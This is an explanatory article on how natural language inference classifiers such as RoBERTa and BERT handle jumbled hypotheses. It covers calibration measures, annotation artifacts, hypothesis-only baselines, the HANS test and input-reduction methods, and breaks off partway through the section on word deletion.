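# How confident natural language inference models are on meaningless text, and what this shows about their understanding

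## Natural language inference, confidence, and inputs that have no correct label

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one short text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, meaning that anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. It may instead contradict the hypothesis, or do neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Researchers have used the task for about twenty years to compare programs that process language, because entailment and contradiction seem central to what sentences mean.

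By 2021 the best programs scored close to 90% on the standard tests. Sorting the words of the hypothesis alphabetically made it unintelligible to readers, but the programs usually still output the same label, with a probability well above 90%. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, concluded that such programs do not understand language and have trouble even recognising it. Judging that conclusion requires care with words like "confident" and "calibrated", which have exact meanings here.

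The pairs below, one for each label, are among the examples from Gupta and colleagues (the second hypothesis keeps its original grammar).

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | In reviewing this history, it's important to make some crucial distinctions. | Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past. |
| Contradiction | … the specific approaches to executing those principles tended to differ among the various sectors. | Specific approaches to each principle is the same in each sector. |
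| Neutral | Nash showed up for an MIT New Year's Eve party clad only in a diaper. | Nash had too many nasty pictures on Instagram. |

### Where the pairs come from and what the classifiers are for

Most of the evidence comes from three English datasets. For the Stanford corpus SNLI (2015), crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three hypotheses about it. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on ambiguous labels, one had to be definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. MNLI (2018) repeats the procedure with premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), annotators for ANLI (2020) received a premise and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that an existing model would get wrong. Other people then checked the successful ones. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence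 in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, count about 550,000 training pairs in SNLI, 393,000 in MNLI and 163,000 in ANLI.

SNLI's labels depend on the assumption that the premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. In one pair, the premise has a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis has a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labeled this a contradiction. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pair is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same road at the same moment; otherwise it is neutral. Annotators worked under this assumption throughout, and classifiers trained on their labels learn to predict as if it holds.

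Chen and colleagues also list uses for such classifiers: text classification, fact verification, detecting "hallucinations" (statements that a language model has made up) and text attribution. To verify a claim, people use the claim as the hypothesis and a retrieved passage as the premise, and test for entailment. To check a machine-written summary, they use the source document as the premise and a sentence of the summary as the hypothesis. For attribution, they test whether a cited page supports the statement that cites it. For text classification, they turn each candidate topic into a hypothesis such as "this text is about sport". Crowd workers don't write the hypothesis to fit the premise in any of these uses. A search engine may return an irrelevant passage, and a badly converted document may contain no sentences at all, so it matters what the classifier outputs for such inputs.

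Researchers had mostly stopped using NLI to test new large language models by late 2024, when Madaan and colleagues found only one major release paper, the one for GPT-3, that reported an NLI score. In 2026 researchers still use NLI data to study how models handle questions on which people disagree.

### How three scores become a probability

A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model that somebody has trained further on labelled pairs. The usual example below is RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters from 2019. For each pair it computes three scores, one per label: $z_E$ for entailment, $z_N$ for neutral and $z_C$ for contradiction. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

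$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

Suppose the scores are 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, here entailment.

The three probabilities always add up to one, so at least one of them is a third or more, and the classifier always outputs a label. It cannot signal that all three labels fit badly, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −16, −19 and −20 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so a pair with three very low scores can produce the same output as a pair with one high score. Training also never rewarded the classifier for withholding judgement, because every training pair had one of the three labels.

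Confidence is the probability of the label that the classifier outputs:

$$\text{confidence}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

With three labels it cannot fall below one third. Entropy takes the other two probabilities into account as well:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and log 3, about 1.10, when the three labels are equally probable. In the example, it is 0.27. Confidence and entropy can differ on particular inputs, but Gupta and colleagues reached the same conclusions with both in their experiments and reported only confidence.

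### Calibration, and what researchers believed about it in 2020

A confidence of 94% is neither good nor bad in itself. It depends on how often the classifier is right when it outputs 94%. A classifier is calibrated if the two agree, a condition which Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, write as

$$\Pr\big(Y^* = \hat{Y} \;\big|\; \max_c p_c(X) = p\big) = p$$

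where $\hat{Y}$ is the label that the classifier outputs and $Y^*$ the correct one. Of all predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, then, 80% should be right.

Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so in practice one sorts them into bins of similar confidence and compares the averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the result:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

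Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin, acc is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is the average confidence of all predictions in the bin.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI. The classifier gave the correct label for 87.31% of the validation pairs, with an average confidence of 98.27%. That confidence implied an error rate of 1.7%, but the actual rate was 12.7%, more than seven times as high. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10.96 percentage points, or about 0.11, and the reported ECE is also 0.11. A bin in which the classifier is underconfident adds to the ECE but reduces the overall gap, so the ECE can be larger than the gap but never smaller. Since the two figures match to two decimals, the classifier must have been overconfident almost everywhere.

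A year earlier, Desai and Durrett (2020) had reported much better results in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and its predecessor BERT on SNLI, then measured the ECE on held-out SNLI pairs and on MNLI, which contains kinds of text that the models had not met in fine-tuning. Averaged over five training runs, RoBERTa's ECE was 1.93% on SNLI and 3.62% on MNLI, while BERT's was 2.54% and 7.03%. ESIM, an older network without such pretraining, had an ECE of 1.33% on SNLI but 12.78% on MNLI. Desai and Durrett concluded that pretrained models are calibrated on data like their training data, even without correction, and are better calibrated than older models on other data. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one fitted number, reduced RoBERTa's ECE on SNLI to 0.84%. In 2020, these results gave reasonable grounds for treating such a classifier's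 confidence as a fair estimate of its chance of being right.

The dataset explains part of the difference between this result and an ECE of 0.11, but not all of it. On SNLI, the RoBERTa-base classifier of Gupta and colleagues had an accuracy of 90.87% and an average confidence of 98.38%, so its ECE was at least 7.5%. Desai and Durrett trained the same model on the same dataset and got an accuracy of 91.23% and an ECE of only 1.93%. The most likely explanation is that the two groups trained the model differently. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three passes through the data, in batches of 32 pairs, and stopped early based on held-out data, while Gupta and colleagues trained for three passes in batches of 8. The standard training objective keeps rewarding higher probabilities on labels that the classifier already gets right, so extra training can raise confidence without improving accuracy.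 Neither group tested this explanation. Still, it seems safe to say that calibration is a property of a particular trained classifier, not of RoBERTa in general.

Even the hard cases of 2020, moreover, consisted of ordinary sentences with a label of their own.

### Inputs with no correct label

Gupta and colleagues define the other kind of case formally. Let $f$ be a function that gives the correct label for every input $x$ of the task. A destructive transformation is a rule $\pi$ that turns $x$ into an invalid input $x' = \pi(x)$, for which $f(x')$ is undefined because none of the labels applies. They devised nine such rules. The simplest to picture is alphabetical sorting, which turns the first hypothesis in the table into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa output entailment with a probability of 0.99 for the original sentence and 0.97 for the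 sorted words.

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and accuracy is undefined for inputs without a correct label, so the term acc($B_m$) in the formula has no value. A model that is highly confident on such inputs is therefore neither overconfident nor well calibrated in the technical sense, though most people would call it overconfident. A classifier with an ECE of zero on MNLI could output anything on sorted words without changing that ECE.

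To call 0.97 the wrong output, one therefore has to say what the right output would have been, and there are several candidates. Gupta and colleagues think a reliable model would give each label equal probability. It would then pick a label at random, with a confidence close to one third, and would agree with its own earlier prediction no more often than chance.

Another answer is "neutral", which the task defines as neither following from the premise nor conflicting with it, and a string of jumbled words does neither. Gupta and colleagues reject this because a jumbled hypothesis is not a sentence at all, so it cannot be a sentence unrelated to the premise. The way annotators use the label supports them. In SNLI, a neutral hypothesis is one that may be true. Chen and colleagues, who labelled claims against retrieved Wikipedia sentences, allowed "neutral" only where a reader could tell that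 the evidence does not bear on the claim. They added a fourth label, "ambiguous", for cases such as those where the answer depends on who "he" refers to. On this reading, "neutral" applies only when the reader has understood both texts. Still, a user who only wants to know whether a document supports a claim would lose little if the classifier labelled gibberish "neutral".

A person asked to label meaningless text would probably refuse. A classifier with three outputs always returns one of them, unless someone adds a fourth label for invalid input or sets a confidence threshold below which the program returns no label.

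Whether a model handles jumbled pairs correctly depends on whether the right output is "neutral" or equal probabilities for all three labels. A classifier that outputs "neutral" with 99% confidence for every jumbled pair would be entirely correct by the first standard and badly wrong by the second. Checking how often its labels match the ones it gave the original pairs would not distinguish it from random guessing. About a third of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI are neutral to begin with, so either would match about a third of the time. Agreement therefore has to be interpreted together with confidence.

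### Inputs on which people disagree

Equal probabilities are also a flawed standard because they would be the right output for a sensible pair on which readers split evenly among the three labels. Readers often disagree about valid pairs. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. These pairs and a third set from a related task make up the ChaosNLI dataset. In one pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis says the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. In another, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says she is listening to music.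 The official label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. Nie and colleagues mixed in pairs with an undisputed label and blocked workers who got too many of them wrong. Some original labels are mistakes, though, and *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) notes that a later dataset, VariErr, separates annotation error from real disagreement on 500 of the MNLI pairs. In the parachute case, everyone understood both sentences but differed over what "falling to safety" takes for granted. The distribution of the 100 answers can serve as a target for the classifier's probabilities. When the words are sorted, readers have no such interpretations to choose between.

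ECE is a poor guide on disputed pairs too, for another reason. Baan and colleagues imagined a classifier that reproduces the human distribution exactly. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI this perfect copy has an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier scores 0.14 and so looks better calibrated. Baan and colleagues propose to compare the probabilities with the human shares $\pi_c$ directly, pair by pair, through half the sum of the absolute differences:

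$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \big|\,p_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\,\big|$$

A classifier that gave 98% to entailment and 1% to each of the other two labels on the parachute pair would score 0.49. The perfect copy scores 0 on every pair, and RoBERTa averages 0.26.

Classifiers are overconfident on disputed pairs by these measures. Nie and colleagues found that the models of 2020 were almost always right where people agreed but barely better than guessing where they disagreed. Li and Michael fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa on different datasets and compared its uncertainty with that of the annotators. The model's uncertainty rose with human disagreement, but more slowly. The classifier trained only on ANLI did worst, perhaps because that dataset includes only examples on which the checkers agreed. Adding SNLI and MNLI to the training data removed most of the difference.

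Newer models do somewhat better. Madaan and colleagues tested base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, two families of large language models, and found their probabilities closer to the human shares than those of the 2020 models, with the larger models closest. Two groups of people still resembled each other far more than any model resembled people. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In six of them, the reasoning brought the probabilities slightly closer to the human distribution on both SNLI and MNLI. They then fed the reasoning text of one model to another. On MNLI, the text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy but under 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. Most of the variation in distance depended on which model answered. Written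 reasoning largely determines which label ranks first, but does little to spread the remaining probability the way people do.

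## Predicting the label from word choice: hypothesis-only classifiers and word overlap

Sorting the words of a hypothesis destroys its grammar but keeps all the words. If a classifier still gives the same label with the same confidence, the words alone may be enough to produce its prediction. In SNLI and MNLI, the words of a hypothesis are often enough to predict the label because of how people wrote the hypotheses.

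### How annotators' habits link words to labels

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) attributed the link between word choice and label to shortcuts that crowd workers took when they had to write three hypotheses for every premise. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailed hypothesis, the worker wrote that at least three people are on a loading dock, leaving out who they are and what they are doing. The neutral hypothesis adds the motive that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction uses "not" to state that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

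The instructions may have encouraged these habits. They included a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the sample hypothesis for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset.

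Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. General words like "instrument" and vague quantities like "some" or "at least" point to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain details that the premise leaves open, such as "tall", "sad" or a clause starting with "because". "Nobody", "no" and "never" point to contradiction, and so does "sleeping", since a sleeping person is not doing the activity in the photograph. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

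Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strong these links are in SNLI. A word unrelated to the labels would occur with each of them about a third of the time. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" and 84% of the 49 occurrences of "cat". Of the 44 occurrences of "tall", 93% were in neutral hypotheses.

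Most of these words are rare. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions and at most 7.6% of MNLI's, so a classifier needs to learn many associations between words and labels to benefit from them. It can also use the hypothesis's length, since half of SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

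### Classifiers that never see the premise

To measure how well these links predict the label, both groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Such a classifier cannot perform the task, because it never sees the text that the hypothesis should be judged against. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that looks only at single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

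Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. They grouped the datasets by whether people wrote the hypotheses for the dataset, people labeled existing pairs, or a program converted data from another task.

| Dataset | What its pairs are about | Origin | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | Written to order | 69.0% | 34.3% |
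| MNLI | Several genres | Written to order | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | School science | Labeled by people | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Common-sense likelihood | Labeled by people | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | Adding or removing an adjective | Labeled by people | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | How word meanings combine | Labeled by people | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Four captions as one premise | Labeled by people | 42.4% | 42.4% |
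| SPR | Properties of participants in events | Converted | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Paraphrases | Converted | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | What a pronoun refers to | Converted | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The MNLI figures come from its development set (the "matched" half) and the others from test sets. The two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request show by far the largest relative gains. On four other datasets, the classifier always output the most common label.

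The gains have different causes. In SPR, the classifier correctly rejected the hypothesis that a campaign was sentient and accepted that experts were. A reader without the premise would give the same answers from knowledge of the world. FN+ is more relevant to meaningless text, because a program created many of its false hypotheses by swapping in an unsuitable word, which often made them ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those the classifier correctly labeled "entailed", 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled "not entailed". The classifier had apparently learned to associate bad grammar with "not entailed".

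A hypothesis-only classifier shows what information a dataset contains, but not how a classifier trained on both texts uses it. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. They tested three of the best models of the time, all trained on full pairs. The strongest, DIIN, got 93.4% of SNLI's easy pairs right but only 72.7% of the hard ones. On matched MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress, which seems fair. But fastText got every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using more than the cues fastText found.

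### Word overlap and the HANS test

The second kind of cue involves both the premise and the hypothesis. Workers often produced an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. According to Gururangan and colleagues, 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words that also occur in their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, if a classifier predicts entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, roughly 96% of those predictions will be correct on SNLI.

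A model that predicts entailment from word overlap will wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, a test set of pairs with this kind of overlap, by generating 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. The templates target three increasingly specific shortcuts. The table shows how many MNLI training pairs support or contradict each shortcut, and how a BERT classifier fine-tuned on MNLI did on HANS.

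| Shortcut: the premise entails … | Pair for which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy where it holds | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
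| any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would give 50%. BERT was right on 84% of MNLI's test pairs, but on HANS it scored far below 50% wherever a shortcut failed. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT's accuracy was 0%. Three linguists who did not know the test averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they did equally well whether the shortcuts gave the right answer or the wrong one, so the shortcuts don't explain their mistakes.

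McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the first shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can learn a separate rule about negation for those pairs and keep the shortcut. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100% and its accuracy on MNLI barely changed. Part of that gain came from learning the templates. When the only passive sentences in the added pairs were ones that did not entail their hypothesis, BERT misclassified every passive sentence that did.

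Later models do better but still perform poorly. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned base-size models on MNLI and averaged the results over five training runs. On the HANS pairs without entailment, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) scored 9.6%, BERT 32.4% and RoBERTa 50.1%. All three scored above 97% on the pairs with entailment. Two BERT models that differed only in the random starting point of their training scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS overall.

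Delbari and Pilehvar dispute the usual reading of these scores. In a fine-tuned classifier, an encoder turns the pair into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns those numbers into scores. They froze the encoder and fitted a new linear boundary to its numbers for HANS pairs. This boundary separated entailment from non-entailment with 95.6% accuracy for BERT and 95.4% for RoBERTa, compared with about 56% when they shuffled the labels. The encoder had kept the two kinds of pairs apart, but the final layer had put the boundary in the wrong place. Because HANS consists of only 30 templates, the new boundary may separate templates rather than valid and invalid inferences, and the shuffled labels do not rule this out. However, the separation improved as they fine-tuned BERT on more of MNLI, which contains none of the templates. At the least, a wrong output does not prove that the model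 has lost the relevant information about the sentence.

Delbari and Pilehvar also tried to remove the overlap cue. They selected training pairs from MNLI so that the three labels were equally common at every level of overlap. BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs without entailment rose from 32.4% to 48.8%, but its accuracy on the pairs with entailment fell from 97.7% to 79.1%, and its overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 63.9%. They take this as evidence that overlap was not the main cause of the failure. The results are equally consistent with the model having relied on overlap, then relying on it less after the change without learning a better way to predict the label.

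### How word weights produce confidence on nonsense

Why would such cues make a classifier confident about text that nobody can read? Imagine a classifier that only adds up word weights. Each word in the hypothesis adds some number of points to each label's score:

$$z_c = \sum_{w \in \text{hypothesis}} \theta_c(w)$$

Suppose "nobody" adds 2 points to contradiction, "sleeping" adds 1.5, and every other weight is zero. For "nobody is sleeping", contradiction gets 3.5 points and the other two labels get none. The softmax function turns this into

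$$p_C = \frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{3.5} + e^0 + e^0} = \frac{33.1}{35.1} \approx 94\%$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so "sleeping nobody is" also gets 94%. Deleting "is" does not change the score, and "nobody" alone still gets 79%. The premise has no effect on any of these scores.

Weights of this size are realistic. In the SNLI counts by Poliak and colleagues, 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" and 84% of those of "cat" are in contradictions. If the rest split evenly between the other two labels, "sleeping" favors contradiction over each of them by about 15 to 1, and "cat" by about 10 to 1. Adding points multiplies these odds. A classifier that treated the two words as independent evidence would therefore favor contradiction by about 154 to 1 over each other label, with 99% confidence, for any hypothesis containing both. Words in real sentences are not independent, so this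 figure is too high, but it shows how a few moderate links can add up to near certainty.

If the classifier also uses word overlap as a cue, by counting how many words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, sorting does not change that count either.

Such a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary pairs and still be 94% confident on jumbled words, because it applies a reliable rule to a kind of input that was not in its training data.

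BERT and RoBERTa do take word order into account, so the invented classifier shows only that word cues could produce the effect. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) measured how much single words contribute in a real model. They gave ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, inputs with one word in one text and nothing in the other. Compared with words that have a weak statistical link to a label, strongly linked words raised the label's average probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa on RTE, a much smaller dataset with two labels, the difference was only 2.2 points for entailment. Single words therefore affect the model's probabilities, but on average by far less than the invented weights would. Gardner and colleagues did not test whether the effects of several words add up.

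### When a correlation is spurious

Researchers usually call these links spurious correlations, but they disagree about what the term covers. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) compares several definitions. Some researchers mean patterns that result from the annotation process, while others mean features that work for particular examples but fail in general. Gardner and colleagues give the broadest definition, counting every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

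They argue from what it takes to understand a sentence. "Amazing" occurs more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows that it can also occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone. The meaning of a text lies in how its words combine. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature $x_i$ provides any information about the label $y$. With two labels, this means

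$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Real datasets do not satisfy this condition, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of human bias to explain why. Suppose a writer draws examples from an ideal, unbiased source. Whenever "amazing" comes up with a negative label, the writer discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. The share of positive labels among the examples with "amazing" is then

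$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The share is one half when $r = 0$ and two thirds when $r = 0.5$. Collecting more examples in the same way leaves the share unchanged, but makes its deviation from one half easier to detect with a statistical test and easier for a model to learn in training.

Their test compares a word's observed share $\hat{p}$ with the share $p_0$ expected without bias, which is one third for SNLI, given $n$ occurrences of the word:

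$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Since they tested about 28,000 different words, they required very strong evidence for each. At their threshold, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artifact, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore picks out common words that earlier lists had missed. "For" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link to neutral, and "there" had the strongest for entailment.

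Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to judging words by their correlation with the label, and argues that the test should be whether changing the word would change the label. Using a toy grammar, he shows that a word can correlate with a label even when replacing it would never change the label, and that a word can determine the label without correlating with it. For example, inserting "not" into a hypothesis can turn an entailment into a contradiction, or the reverse. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, "not" would have no correlation with either label, yet a model that ignored it would fail. Almost every word correlates with some label to some degree, so Eisenstein concludes that people need knowledge of the subject to identify the harmful correlations.

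His objection weakens the claim that every such correlation is a defect in the data. "Animal" correlates with entailment partly because a text about a dog does entail that there is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues warn that discarding all the easy examples would also discard such inferences. Deleting every contradiction containing "no" would create a new artifact, because "no" would then occur mostly in the other two classes. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* extends the argument of Gardner and colleagues from single words to some combinations of words, and questions whether balancing a dataset can remove all spurious correlations.

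The choice of definition matters less than it might seem for jumbled text, because sorting the words preserves every link between a single word and a label, whether it came from a worker's habit or from a fact about dogs. A classifier that relied only on legitimate word knowledge would still be confident about a sorted hypothesis.

### Tests that change the premise

A model trained on a dataset that allows a shortcut may not take it. The simplest check is to train a classifier on full pairs and then test it without the premises. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) did this with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on MNLI. All three fell to between 35% and 36% accuracy, no better than always choosing the most common label, although a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone reaches about 55%. The study treats this as a sign that the models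 do not exploit artifacts. But a pair without a premise is unlike anything in the training data, so the scores may be low only because the input was unfamiliar.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used a better test. They kept the hypothesis, telltale words included, and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis says she is riding her ox in a desert, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A classifier that relies only on the hypothesis would still output contradiction.

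They edited 50 pairs for each of the six possible label changes, 300 in all. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting classifier had labeled correctly, since those were the most likely to contain artifacts. One of the two wrote the edits, and the other labeled the edited pairs without seeing the intended labels. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. They then used RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on both texts of SNLI's original pairs, to label the edited pairs.

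| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy on the new label |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

The average is 73%. A word-counting classifier that saw both texts got only 16% right, about half the score expected from guessing. This was partly expected, because the researchers had chosen pairs on which the cues led to the old label. But the score does show that the edits had not introduced new telltale words that gave RoBERTa the answer.

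In a second set of 300 examples, a third sentence made a neutral hypothesis more or less likely, and Srikanth and Rudinger edited the hypothesis to reverse that effect. RoBERTa labeled 75% to 76% of the edited examples correctly, while the word-counting classifier got 24% right. RoBERTa's confidence in the old label dropped after most edits. In a small cluster of examples, that confidence stayed high, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to artifacts strong enough to override the edited text.

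The change from neutral to entailment is the exception, and they do not explain it. Neutral hypotheses typically add a detail or a motive, which the edited premise then has to supply. The classifier may have learned to treat such additions as neutral whatever the premise contains. With only 50 pairs per row, the figures are imprecise, but the gap between 42% and the next lowest score, 76%, is too large to be sampling error.

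Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only classifier is a warning that full models might ignore the premise, but not proof that they do. Using the whole input is necessary for real inference, but they don't claim it is sufficient. Their result rules out the additive classifier as a full account of RoBERTa, at least for readable text. All their edited premises were proper sentences, so the experiment doesn't show what RoBERTa relies on when a text has no meaning.

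Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and came to a more mixed conclusion. They took pairs that a model had labeled as entailment or contradiction, replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset, and measured how often the model changed its label to neutral (or to non-entailment in datasets with two labels). They call this share attentiveness. When they checked 50 new MNLI pairs by hand, the old label was wrong every time, so an attentive model should score close to 100%. They left out SNLI because neutral was correct for only 70% of its new pairs in the same check. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene, so two random captions about "a man" easily contradict each other.

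On RTE, the fine-tuned models scored between 97% and 100% on attentiveness. On MNLI, twelve models scored between 46.9% (T5-1.1-base) and 81.8% (Flan-T5-base), so even the best model kept its label for almost one in five unrelated premises. Larger models did not always score higher; BERT-base scored 74.6% and BERT-large 64.3%. Strong artifacts in a dataset did not always lead to low scores either. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, models trained without the passage did very well, yet models trained on the full input scored about 98% or higher.

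A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that relies entirely on word overlap would score well on this test but still fail HANS. The test also leaves out every pair that the model originally labeled neutral. The low scores on MNLI are therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the high scores on RTE are of sound reasoning.

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that receive a few solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. GPT-3 scored 92.9% on MNLI with no examples, 66.0% with three (one per label), and 62.0% with nine, even though its ordinary accuracy went up. They suggest that GPT-3 may have seen MNLI in training and memorized its labels. Memorization alone would not explain the drop, since the model was the same with and without examples.

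Adding pairs with a random premise and the label "neutral" to MNLI's training data raised the attentiveness of fine-tuned T5-large from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Adding such pairs to GPT-3's prompt raised its attentiveness by about ten points but lowered its accuracy by eleven points.

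## Deleting words until one or two remain

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from the hypothesis one at a time for as long as the classifier kept its label. Usually only one or two words remained. The purpose of this procedure, which they call input reduction, was to explain predictions. After deleting every word that makes no difference to the label, one would expect the remaining words to be those that affect it.

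### How input reduction works

Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability of label $y$ for input $x$, where $y$ is the label that the classifier output for the full pair. The importance of a word $x_i$ is the amount by which this probability falls without the word:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the input without word $i$. If the probability of contradiction is 0.95 for a full hypothesis and 0.80 without the word "not", then "not" has an importance of 0.15. A negative value means that the classifier is more confident without the word.

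The exact calculation requires one run of the classifier for every word. Feng and colleagues used a faster approximation. The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding $e_i$, and the gradient measures how quickly the probability changes as those numbers change. Setting the embedding to zero is roughly like deleting the word, so

$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(y \mid x)$$

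One forward and one backward pass through the network compute this value for all words at once. Feng and colleagues report that the approximation selected the same words for deletion as the exact calculation.

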